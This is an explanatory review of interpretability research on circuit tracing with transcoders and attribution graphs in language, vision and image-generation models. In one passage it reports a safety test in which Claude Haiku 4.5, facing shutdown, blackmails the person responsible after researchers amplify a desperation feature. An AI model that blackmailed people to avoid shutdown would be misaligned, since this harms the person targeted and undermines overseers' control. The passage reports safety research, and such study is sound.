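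One graph therefore suggests that the model uses its general knowledge of grammar and adds a memorised correction, while the other suggests that it only looks up a memorised string. In new tests, the verb-list features were active on 11 of 20 prompts with verb lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing these features made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a licence that the researchers had invented.

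These tests support the first explanation because they show that the features affect grammar in the original model, not only in the transcoder. They don't show how much the model normally relies on the features to complete the real licence. The CLT might also have missed them for a more ordinary reason, such as having too few features. The researchers say they can't be certain which graph is right.

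The Copenhagen prompt described earlier raises the same problem. The CLT graph merges the chain of Copenhagen features but loses their exchange with the Denmark features. Ameisen and colleagues defend such merging because it makes a graph much easier to read and spares researchers from grouping the copies by hand. They accept that the CLT is unfaithful here if the original model contains the exchange.

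Their defence works well for the Copenhagen copies, since showing a feature once loses little if later layers only amplify it. It works less well for Denmark, which is a different feature that the model may compute at one layer and use at another. Blocking what the Copenhagen features pass to the Denmark features in the original model could test this. The merged graph would be a fair summary if the later activity survived, but would have left out a necessary step if that activity collapsed.

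Small circuits can also be misleading in networks trained to have mostly zero weights. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports evidence that one method, which looks for small circuits that still perform a task well, selects unfaithful ones.

### Testing the features themselves

A path that looks faithful may still connect features that the model doesn't have. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recover the true features of synthetic activations, where those features are known. They placed 3,200 feature directions in 100 dimensions and activated about 20 at a time, some much more often than others. They trained four types of SAE, each also with 3,200 features. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features.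 The fourth, which allows a fixed number of active features on each input, recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were among those activated most often.

A second experiment, on activations from real language models, held part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits to the model, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. A good score on such tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

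Training can still change partly random directions a lot. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, so it could reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start. That may be enough to pick out a real feature. Both experiments used SAEs, and transcoders could do better or worse.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared the Jacobian of a transcoder with that of the MLP it imitates, as Olah had suggested. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. Almost all of it came from features that closely resemble a single neuron of the original MLP. The remaining features alone reached only about 0.05.

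Researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other, and nearly half of those resembled single neurons. If most features change from one training run to the next, a graph built from them depends partly on the run that produced them.

Olah's point about superposition applies to the Jacobian comparison, since even an excellent transcoder shouldn't match every small entry. But superposition alone would probably not reduce the similarity to 0.05. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test how these transcoders respond to interventions, so a feature with a poor score might still predict the effect of steering.

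They also found a possible sign of the CLT shortcut. In CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, features that relied more on writing to later layers tended to resemble single neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They consider this preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. However, a genuine feature that the model spreads over several layers would also not resemble any single neuron.

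### Random networks and rival explanations

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so some gave positive results by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar failures from research on neural networks. SAEs, probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activations) and methods for finding circuits have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The paper calls on researchers to test each finding against an explicit alternative. The simplest is to apply the same method to randomised copies of the network and compute

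p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of copies)

If none of 20 random copies does as well as the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applies this test to probes on BERT, an early language model. Probes at every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 randomised copies of the model. In a test on parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the copies. Much of the information was already present in the vectors for individual words, and the random layers passed it on. An early-layer feature that responds to a word might likewise reveal little about what the model has computed.

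None of these experiments used attribution graphs. An equivalent test would train transcoders on randomised copies of a language model and count how often researchers found a convincing path in the graphs. That would take a lot of compute for a large model, and it would not cast doubt on every result. A random network doesn't answer "Austin", so a comparison with one can't account for why swapping the Texas features for California ones produces "Sacramento". In such cases, the more serious alternative explanation is that the answer depends on a different path through the same trained model.

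The paper gives a minimal example in which an input X is either 0 or 1. Two nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A researcher who sets B to zero finds that A alone reproduces the output, so A looks like the complete circuit. A researcher who sets A to zero instead would conclude the same about B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between them, because they are the same size.

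Interventions on single nodes do show which circuit is correct. Suppose X is 1 and a researcher sets A to 0. The circuit that contains only A predicts an output of 0, but B keeps the real output at 1. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts every result correctly. The greater-than study of GPT-2 may be a real case of competing explanations, since neurons and CLT features gave different accounts of the same behaviour.

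Such checks are harder on larger graphs. Some backup paths may show up only when a researcher disables two nodes together, and a pruned graph with 200 nodes has 19,900 pairs to test.

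## Connections between features across all inputs

Even a faithful attribution graph explains only one prompt. The Dallas graph shows how the Texas features led to "Austin", but not what else activates those features or what they do in a text about oil. The circuits in InceptionV1 apply to every image because researchers read them from the model's weights, which don't change between images. Ameisen and colleagues want to explain language models in the same way, through understandable units joined by understandable connections that hold for every input. They acknowledge that attribution graphs don't achieve this.

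With a diagram of how features connect across all inputs, a researcher could look up everything that feeds into a feature for harmful requests without finding a prompt for each trigger. Ameisen and colleagues did this for some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the inputs were features for many specific kinds of harm. But they found most such connections hard to understand.

### Virtual weights

Dunefsky and colleagues had already split each edge between transcoder features into an activation, which depends on the input, and a dot product, which doesn't. The fixed part is called a virtual weight. A CLT feature writes to several layers, so its virtual weight adds up all the decoder vectors that the later feature can read:

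V(s → t) = (Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓ) · e_t

Here d_s,ℓ is again the vector that source feature s writes to layer ℓ, and e_t is the encoder vector of target feature t. In the earlier example, the dot products of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 add up to a virtual weight of 0.6, which doesn't depend on how active the source is.

The virtual weight between two features covers only what passes between them at the same token. An edge in an attribution graph also includes what attention heads carry from other tokens, which changes with the attention patterns. Researchers could compute another virtual weight for every head, but they would still need to know which tokens each head attends to and when, and to account for chains of heads.

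### Why unrelated features are connected

Virtual weights have a more basic problem, which the pentagon described earlier illustrates. That toy network stores five features in two dimensions and only has to copy each feature to itself. Ideally, each feature would have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to the other four. But each feature also has a weight of 0.31 to the two features 72 degrees away and −0.81 to the two that are 144 degrees away, because those are the dot products of their directions. These extra connections are called interference weights. They don't help the network copy features, and they exist only because the features overlap.

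Millions of CLT features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair has some connection. In a stream with 2,304 dimensions, the dot product of two random directions of length 1 typically has a magnitude of about 0.02. But the largest among a trillion random pairs would be about 0.15, and a CLT with 30 million features has hundreds of trillions of pairs. A feature for tax law could have a large weight to a feature for board games by chance. If the two are never active together, the weight may never affect the output, so training would do little to remove it.

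In a preliminary note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained two copies of a small network from different random starting values. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring the small weights couldn't separate them. They also write that avoiding interference weights was Anthropic's main reason for studying one prompt at a time.

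The problem also seems to occur in real models. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature in 18L lead to features with no clear connection to games. They then examined the connections of 1,000 features over about 150 million tokens. Even in the top millionth of positive weights, a significant share joined features that were never active together. This evidence is only suggestive, because some of those pairs might be active together in rarer texts.

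### Counting which features are active together

One remedy is to combine each virtual weight with statistics from real text. Expected residual attribution (ERA) is the average contribution that source i makes while target j is active:

ERA(i → j) = V(i → j) · E[aᵢ · 1(aⱼ > 0)]

Here E is the average over a large sample of tokens, and 1(aⱼ > 0) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. Weak activations are often polysemantic, so Ameisen and colleagues prefer a target-weighted version (TWERA), which gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active:

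TWERA(i → j) = V(i → j) · E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

Suppose a sample has ten tokens and the "say a game name" feature is active on two of them, with an activation of 4 on the first and 1 on the second. The table lists five invented sources.

| Source | Virtual weight | Activation | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | 0.5 | 3 on token 1 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Toys | 0.5 | 3 on token 2 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
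| Common words | 0.05 | 30 on tokens 1 and 2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Tax law | 2.0 | 3 on tokens 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Film titles | −2.0 | 3 on tokens 5 and 6 | 0 | 0 |

Both corrections remove the large but unused weight from tax law, and TWERA also ranks board games above toys. When Ameisen and colleagues sorted the real feature's connections by TWERA, many more of them made sense, including one to a feature for ultimate frisbee.

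The common-words feature shows a weakness of TWERA, which ranks it first because it is so active, even though its virtual weight is tiny. Ameisen and colleagues found many such cases, so TWERA both filters out interference and reorders the remaining connections according to the text in the sample.

The film-titles feature shows a worse problem. Suppose that tokens 5 and 6 would have activated the game feature if the film feature hadn't suppressed it. The negative weight then has an important effect, but because it keeps the game feature off, the two features are never active together and both scores are zero, just as they are for the useless weight from tax law. These scores would also miss the connections through which Claude 3.5 Haiku's "known answer" features keep the "can't answer" features off.

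*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces WeightLens, a method meant to describe features without depending on a dataset. It keeps only the connections that are statistical outliers, follows them back to words that should activate a feature, and runs the model on those words to check that they do. For features that respond to particular words regardless of context, its descriptions were at least as good as those from existing methods. But it can't check the words that a feature promotes in the output, and it doesn't produce stable descriptions of features that depend on context.

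### All sums up to 99 + 99

Another way to reduce interference is to study fewer features. Ameisen and colleagues returned to the 10,000 addition prompts and kept only features active on at least 10 of them. In 18L, this left 2,931 features and at most about 4.3 million pairs, compared with about 50 trillion pairs in a CLT of 10 million features.

Most of the remaining connections were understandable. Features for one of the two numbers feed lookup features for combinations of both, which feed features for properties of the sum. In the graph for 36 + 59, the path for the last digit runs from 6 and 9 to sums ending in 5. In the wider diagram, features for sums ending in 5 also receive input from other lookup features, such as the one for 7 and 8. Lookup features also promote answers directly. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers.

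This selection doesn't require two features to be active together, so it can keep inhibitory connections that TWERA would miss. The researchers could also check each connection against the plots of both features over all 10,000 sums. But the diagram begins after attention has brought both numbers to the equals sign, and virtual weights don't explain how attention does this.

### Measuring every weight in a tiny model

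None of these methods directly tests whether a particular weight is interference. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, tested this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and wrote out all the connections among tokens, positions, features and logits. This gave about 331 million virtual weights, because each pair has its own weight instead of sharing the 256 dimensions of the residual stream.

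The model correctly predicts "E" after "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose last token is "IN". Yet the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. Tokens and logits have known meanings, so a badly chosen feature can't explain this result.

Turner and colleagues gave each weight two scores. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities. For a weight w that leads directly to a logit, it is

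effectiveness = ½ w² · E[s² p(1 − p)]

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability of the token that the weight promotes. A weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores about 0.0002 when s is 1. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.105, about 500 times as much. A large weight can therefore be ineffective if other parts of the model have already made its token very unlikely. The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

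Helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises, on average, when the researchers remove the weight. A negative value means the weight is harmful. Helpfulness is the more direct test, but most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so the researchers used about a billion tokens to estimate it for a sample of weights.

The size of a weight did not reliably predict either score. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text promote pieces of Chinese characters, as expected, but those of a feature for French word endings promote Arabic script. Effectiveness was a better guide to whether a weight was helpful. In every group of connections the researchers sampled, the most effective weights were helpful, while the less effective ones included both helpful and harmful weights.

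For weights that lead to features, the researchers also addressed the problem with inhibition by calculating what the target's activation would be without the weight, even if the target was off. In the earlier example, where a "can't answer" feature has inputs of +3 and −4, removing the −4 would raise the activation from 0 to 3, so the method attributes that difference to the inhibitory weight. This helped explain a feature that is active on line breaks in code. The feature receives information through attention that the text is code, and negative weights from other kinds of white space keep it off until a line break appears.

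The researchers then removed the least effective weights and measured the loss in nats, a unit of prediction error. The original model's loss was 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for random guessing.

| Weights kept | Number | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Most of the connections are therefore unnecessary, but 50 million is still about 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When the researchers kept only 1 per cent of the connections, which is close to the original model's parameter count, the model's predictions became much worse.

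A better score probably wouldn't solve this, since nearly half of the sampled weights were helpful on average. Many of them help very little, and Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4 per cent of the weights account for 90 per cent of the total helpfulness. Keeping only those would still leave about 8 million connections in a one-layer model, and removing all the others at once could have effects that the individual scores don't predict. Turner and colleagues think better units are needed, such as groups of tokens that share a language or part of speech, so that one connection could replace many.

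The model's loss was still falling when training ended, so a fully trained model might have a different share of interference. The model also has only one layer, so it has none of the connections between features in different layers that make up most of a CLT's wiring diagram.

Researchers could instead train the features to have few connections. *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a method that learns which virtual weights to switch off while it trains the features. The remaining weights can be negative, so features can still inhibit each other. In a first test on Pythia-70M, many features and connections looked understandable, but a typical feature still had about 100 inputs. Most features also stopped activating, and the reconstruction error was high. The author doubted that the results gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights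 of ordinary SAEs.

### Predicting which features will steer a model

An incomplete list of connections can still be useful. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner describe two features active when a model reads a question about the colour of grass. Both respond to texts about green and promote words for green. Suppressing one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other has no effect.

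Their strongest outgoing connections, ranked by TWERA, explain the difference. The feature that changes the answer leads to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other leads to features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. When the researchers asked the model for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. This is good evidence for the interpretation because the researchers used the connections to predict that the feature would matter on a new prompt.

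They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. In the table, a score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information given | Average rank |
|---|---|
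| Texts that activate the feature | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its outgoing connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing. Connections helped more than promoted words did, but the improvement was modest. In a group of four, a score of 0.355 puts the right feature just below second place on average. Ten groups are also too few to give a precise estimate.

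The researchers also used the method in a safety test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 learns that it faces shutdown and has an opportunity to blackmail the person responsible. The model normally recognises the test and refuses to blackmail them. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of talking about it. Amplifying that feature led the model to blackmail the person, while amplifying any of the others did not.

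## Circuit tracing in vision, vision-language and image-generating models

Researchers now use transcoders and attribution graphs to trace circuits in models that recognise images, answer questions about them or generate them. The mathematics carries over from language models but is harder to apply to images.

An image usually has more positions than a short prompt. One version of CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 49 patches. DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, divides the same image into 256, and the image generator FLUX.1 uses 1,024 positions for a 512-by-512 image. A feature can be a separate node at every position where it is active.

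Labelling features is also harder on images than on text, where a researcher can read the words around the token where a feature is active. On images, researchers usually look at the patches where the feature is strongest, but attention has already mixed information from the rest of the image into those patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced feature activations in CLIP back to the input patches that caused them, and found that these were often not the patches where the feature was active. One feature that seemed to respond to an open mouth also depended on eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better label.

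A trace also needs a starting point. In a language model, this is the score of the next token, but an image encoder outputs only a vector, and an image generator produces a picture over several steps.

Finally, every patch can attend to every other patch, whereas a token in a language model can usually attend only to itself and earlier tokens. This adds routes between features, but it doesn't create loops in the graph, because edges still run from earlier layers to later ones. Frozen attention is also still linear, whichever way the information moves.

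### From colours and objects to abstract concepts

Abstract concepts such as anger have no appearance, but CLIP can often recognise an icon that stands for one. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, tested whether encoders do this through concrete cues, such as the flames, face and pinkish colours that an icon for "angry" might contain. The title refers to metonymy, in which one thing stands for another closely related to it.

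They chose 1,355 words that people rate as abstract but easy to picture, such as "chemistry", and collected 269,610 icons for them. GPT-5-nano listed what was visible in each icon and sorted the items into perceptual properties (colours, shapes and textures), objects, abstract ideas and text. People who checked a sample found that, on average, 0.68 of the ten items listed for an icon were missing from it.

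The researchers traced 3,000 icons. A third didn't contain the concept's name, a third mainly spelled it out, and a third combined the name with pictures. For CLIP, they started tracing from the similarity between the image's vector and the vector for the concept's name, which works like a logit. The correct concept scored highest for 74.3 per cent of the icons.

DINO has no vectors for words, so two substitutes were tried. The first was the average vector of other icons for the same concept, and the second was the sum of the outputs of the transcoder features most strongly associated with the concept. The second is partly circular, because it uses transcoder features to define the target they are supposed to explain.

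#### Averaging over patches

The researchers trained a separate transcoder for each of the encoder's 12 layers, with 49,152 features per layer and 1,024 active at each position. Replacing all 12 of CLIP's MLPs with these transcoders lowered its accuracy on the icons only from 74.3 to 72.9 per cent. The replacement models for language described earlier performed much worse, but they were also much sparser. The CLIP transcoders have more active features at each position than the residual stream has dimensions (768), so accurate reconstruction is weaker evidence that they found the encoder's own features.

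With 49 patches, 12 layers and 1,024 active features at each position, one image could have about 600,000 feature nodes. Ding and colleagues averaged each feature's activation over all the patches, which leaves one node per feature. About 95 per cent of the features are inactive on any given image, so roughly 29,000 nodes remain before further selection.

Averaging discards the position of each feature. A feature that is strongly active on one patch can have the same average as one that is weakly active everywhere. The circuit also can't show how features are arranged, such as the windows above wheels that excite InceptionV1's car neuron.

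Averaging over patches can produce a misleading edge. The researchers calculate an edge as the source feature's activation multiplied by a fixed dot product. Suppose an image has two patches, with a "red" feature active at 10 only on the left patch and a "circle" feature active only on the right. The red feature's average activation is 5, so if the dot product is 0.2, the edge is 5 × 0.2 = 1. But without attention, the red feature's output on the left patch can't reach the circle feature on the right.

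#### How MassFlow assigns credit

To rank the features, Ding and colleagues defined a measure called MassFlow. They keep only the positive edges, give the output a MassFlow of 1, and pass it backwards in proportion to each edge:

MF(s) = Σ_t MF(t) · A(s → t) / Σ_s′ A(s′ → t)

Here A(s → t) is the weight of the edge from feature s to target t, and the sum in the denominator covers all positive edges into t. Suppose the score for "angry" receives 3 from a face feature, 1 from a fire feature and −2 from a smile feature. The smile feature is excluded because its edge is negative, so the face feature's share is 0.75 and the fire feature's is 0.25. If a red feature supplies a third of the face feature's positive input and all of the fire feature's, its MassFlow is 0.75 × ⅓ + 0.25 = 0.5.

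The influence measure for language models counts negative edges by their absolute value, whereas MassFlow ignores inhibition. MassFlow also counts the same credit again at each earlier step, so the values for a whole circuit can add up to more than 1. Since these circuits have no error nodes, MassFlow doesn't show how much of the computation the transcoders missed.

#### What the circuits contained

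The researchers labelled each feature with the items listed by GPT-5-nano whose presence best matched the feature's activity across a concept's icons. For each image, they allowed only labels for items in it. A feature that responds to something GPT-5-nano didn't list therefore gets the nearest available word. When a majority of people chose the same type, such as "perceptual" or "object", their choice matched the assigned type in 84.6 per cent of cases.

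In CLIP, most MassFlow is in the early and middle layers, with peaks in the first two layers and again in layers 4 and 5. Colours, shapes and textures dominate at every depth, but the share of objects, abstract ideas and text gradually rises with depth. The expected order, from colours and shapes to objects to abstract concepts, is therefore a trend across many circuits, but some individual paths consist mostly of perceptual features from start to finish, and others mostly of object features. The feature labels along a path also don't always get steadily closer in meaning to the target.

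Icons that spell out the concept produced a distinct set of paths from perceptual features to features for text. One path for "bang" runs from "black, stroke" through "cartoon, bright" to "font". DINO showed the same broad trend across layers, but its paths to features for text were much weaker, as expected for an encoder trained without captions.

Annotators also judged 300 strong links between a concrete feature and an abstract concept. They saw a specific relation between the two in 74.6 per cent of the cases on which a majority agreed, compared with 22.9 per cent for mismatched pairs. They classed 45.6 per cent as strict metonymy. The strongest features mostly didn't match the words that appear most often with the concept in CLIP's training captions, and the average correlation was only about 0.07. This suggests that the circuits don't simply repeat associations from the captions, although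 noisy labels could also produce a low correlation.

#### Disturbing the circuit

The researchers tested whether CLIP uses these paths by adding random noise to the output of the features on them. At the second-highest noise level, disturbing the features that carried half of the MassFlow made the correct concept about seven times less likely. At the highest level, the loss rose by 1.45 to 3.40, depending on how much of the circuit they disturbed. Disturbing the same number of features outside the circuit raised the loss by at most 0.006. The two sets of features were not matched for how active they were, so the comparison may exaggerate the circuit's importance.

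A second test removed everything except the circuit, which then did no better than a random set of features of the same size. When the researchers also restored the most active 4 per cent of the features outside the circuit, the score returned to 98 per cent of the original. Restoring those same features alongside a random set instead of the circuit didn't bring the score back.

The circuit therefore seems necessary but is far from sufficient. An average circuit has only 162 features, and the additional 4 per cent amounts to more than 1,000, even if it counts only features active on the image. So most of the features needed to recognise the icon are missing from the diagram.

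### Cross-layer transcoders and convolutional networks

Ding and colleagues used per-layer transcoders. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues trained CLTs on two versions of CLIP, with 128 active features per position. The table gives the 49-patch version's accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories when the researchers replaced different parts of its MLP computation.

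| MLPs replaced | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| All 12 layers, classification position only | 80.9% | 80.5% |
| Last five layers, all positions | 80.4% | 80.0% |
| All 12 layers, all positions | 68.9% | 70.1% |

The second row is weak evidence that the transcoders can replace the MLPs, because this test leaves the original MLPs in place at all 49 patches, and CLIP takes its answer from an extra position that gathers information from those patches. In the last row, where the transcoders replace the MLPs at the patches too, accuracy falls by more than ten points and the CLT does slightly worse than per-layer transcoders. The version of CLIP with smaller patches did better, with accuracy falling from 84.3 to between 70.8 and 83.1 per cent depending on how the researchers enforced sparsity.

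Ding and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in a similar encoder and lost only 1.4 points, but they allowed eight times as many active features. The two studies used different images, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that a vision transformer is hard to imitate with few active features.

Chatzoudis and colleagues didn't trace paths between features. They measured how much each earlier layer contributes to the CLT's output at a later one. If c_i is the contribution of layer i and ŷ is the sum of all contributions, the layer's share is

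share_i = (c_i · ŷ) / ‖ŷ‖²

For example, if two layers contribute (3, 1) and (1, −1), their sum is (4, 0) and their shares of it are 0.75 and 0.25. Most of the output at the patches came from features in the same layer, while the output at the classification position came from features in many layers.

The researchers tested these shares by removing layers' contributions to the last MLP output. On the ImageNet categories, removing the top-ranked layer's contribution lowered accuracy from 80.5 to 74.9 per cent, while keeping only the top four layers' contributions preserved accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images, the two changes lowered accuracy by almost the same amount. The tests show which parts of the CLT matter to its own reconstruction. The original encoder may not build its last layer from the same sources, since CLTs can learn to produce an answer directly from early layers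 even when the model computes it in steps. The analysis also leaves out attention, which the researchers plan to add.

Other work on circuits and replacement models for vision transformers includes *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025). *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) points out that methods for language models had settled on describing circuits through edges, while vision research had mostly used neurons, channels or features. It examines whether edge-based circuits can also be found in vision transformers.

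*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) extends circuit tracing in InceptionV1, a convolutional network, to later layers, where polysemantic neurons had hindered it. The method removes the activation direction that best matches an SAE feature, finds the direction in the next layer that changes most, and matches that to a feature there. One resulting circuit leads from a feature for animal faces to one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two that seem to detect dog legs. The features in this circuit depend mainly on neurons with 5-by-5 windows, one of several window sizes that InceptionV1 uses in parallel. Following only the largest change makes the chain easy to read but would miss a feature that has small effects on many others.

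### Image tokens inside a language model

A vision-language model passes an image through an encoder and gives the result to a language model as extra tokens, so the word it predicts next is a natural starting point for a trace. Two 2026 studies used this approach on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Its encoder divides an image into 4,096 patches and pools them into 256 tokens, which pass through 34 language-model layers.

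*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* describes training per-layer transcoders for the language-model part on text, photographs and questions about images. The researchers adapted circuit-tracer so that image tokens could read from each other in both directions. They didn't trace the image encoder, so paths that lead back to the image end at its 256 tokens.

Labelling features is difficult because an image token doesn't correspond neatly to one part of the picture. The researchers used the encoder's attention to make heat maps of the regions each token might represent, but the maps sometimes highlighted nothing relevant. Adding about 30 pictures of sea otters made the features in a sea otter graph much easier to understand. Collecting examples for about 1,000 features in one graph took 20 hours on an H100, compared with 20 minutes for the graph itself.

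#### Mars, sea otters and six fingers

Given a picture of Mars, the model completes "This is the planet" with "Mars". In the graph, visual features for planets lead to more specific ones, then to a feature that responds to both the word "Mars" and the planet's appearance. The planet features also activate features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contains neither. When the researchers suppressed the visual Mars features in the middle layers and turned on those from a picture of Earth, the later features changed to ones for Earth, and so did the answer.

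A picture of a sea otter activated a feature for sea lions, which look similar, and one for other animals with "sea" in their names, such as sea urchins. It also activated a feature for the Pacific coast from California to Japan. The researchers conclude that the language model keeps some information about visual similarity separate from the meaning of words. Features that combine the two appeared mainly from about layer 20 onward, although numbers were an exception. A picture of an unfinished sum activated features for small numerals already in the lower layers, and other features responded to groups of three objects.

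The model also gave five as the number of fingers in a picture of a hand with six. The graph had a direct path from the image tokens through features for hands and the number five to the answer "5". The researchers found no feature for six objects, and the score for "6" was no higher than for unrelated digits. The model seems to have associated hands with five instead of counting the fingers. But since the researchers hadn't traced the encoder, they couldn't tell whether the encoder had failed to pass on information about the extra finger or the language model hadn't used it.

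These are individual examples from one model. The researchers judged the interventions by looking at how the output changed, and they ran them in a version of Gemma whose MLPs they had replaced with transcoders. Success there is weaker evidence about Gemma itself than success in the original model would be.

#### Visual grounding and hallucination

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, tried to make the analysis more quantitative. They trained transcoders and SAEs for every layer, each with 40,960 features and 64 active at a time. Both left just under 5 per cent of the variance unexplained.

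For each word in an image caption, the researchers multiplied each feature's activation by its estimated effect on the word's score and summed the results for each image patch. They removed the ten highest-ranked patches and measured how much less likely the word became. In their examples, the patches chosen with transcoders matched the word better and had a larger effect than those chosen with SAEs. They didn't report totals over the whole set of captions, so it isn't clear how consistent the advantage is.

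As a control, they paired unrelated images with questions such as "What is the capital of France?". Removing the top patches had almost no effect on the answer, but this alone is weak evidence about transcoders, since removing any patches should leave such an answer unchanged. The graphs are more informative because they contained very few connections from the image to the answer.

They then looked for signs of hallucination in the shape of the graphs. They used 150 of the model's answers about images, of which GPT-5 had labelled 100 as hallucinated. They calculated five properties of each graph, including how far information travelled between tokens and how evenly activation was spread over the features.

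| Average property | Correct answers | Hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes along a path | 3.14 | 3.13 |
| Layers crossed | 32.30 | 32.34 |
| Distance between tokens | 69.6 | 64.5 |
| Entropy of feature activity | 3.75 | 3.71 |
| Share of the strongest feature | 5.0% | 5.3% |

The last three differences were statistically significant but small. A simple classifier using all five properties reached an AUC of 0.68, meaning it ranked a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one about 68 per cent of the time. The paper's random baseline scored 0.55. The signal is too weak for a useful detector, and the distance between tokens could also depend on the length of the question or answer.

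Damianos and colleagues also counted the different words that activate each feature. Only 4 of the 40,960 features responded to a single word, and about half responded to between 21 and 100. They conclude that the features are not monosemantic. But a feature that represented only animals would also respond to many words, so the count doesn't show how many features mix unrelated meanings. The 45 features that were active on every word would be hard to label.

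### Tracing an image as it forms

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each step. It runs the same network at every step, but the input changes from almost pure noise to a nearly finished picture. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied circuit tracing to a version of FLUX.1 that needs only four steps. The model's first 19 blocks have separate streams for the image and the text prompt, which exchange information through attention. The next 38 blocks process both together.

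They trained transcoders for both streams in the first 16 blocks. Each transcoder also receives the current step t, which adjusts its input x before the features read it:

x_mod = x ⊙ (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

The symbol ⊙ means each number in x has its own multiplier. Without this adjustment, one text transcoder had about twice the error, and another needed 3.5 to 5.3 times as many active features for similar accuracy. The adjustment made almost no difference in the image stream.

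The researchers start the trace from a chosen feature, such as one for cat eyes, because no single output number represents "a cat" in a picture. Each graph shows what contributes to that feature's pre-activation at one position and one step. Unlike Ding and colleagues, they keep the positions separate while building the graph, which typically has about 10,000 nodes for an image feature. They then sum each feature's contributions over all positions, which leaves about 900 nodes, and prune these to around 310.

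This order avoids the false edge between a red patch and a circle elsewhere. Summing contributions can still hide a feature that contributes +3 at one position and −3 at another, but the researchers keep a map of where each feature was active. The graphs also leave much unexplained. For image features, nodes for earlier features account for 46 per cent of the part of the pre-activation that depends on the input, and error nodes account for 30 per cent. For text features, earlier features account for 84 per cent.

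#### From the prompt to the picture

Mazur and colleagues built graphs for 20 image features at each of the four steps. Sources in the text stream supplied 89.9 per cent of the total contributions at the first step but only 5.4 per cent at the last, where the image stream supplied the rest. The share of edges crossing between streams fell from 14.9 to 2.0 per cent.

The researchers tested this by suppressing text features for "cat". Suppressing them in the first two steps removed the cat from 26 of 36 images, while suppressing them in the last two removed it from none. Earlier research had found that diffusion models rely on the prompt mainly at the start. The agreement with this independent result is some evidence for the method, and the graphs add detail about the layers involved.

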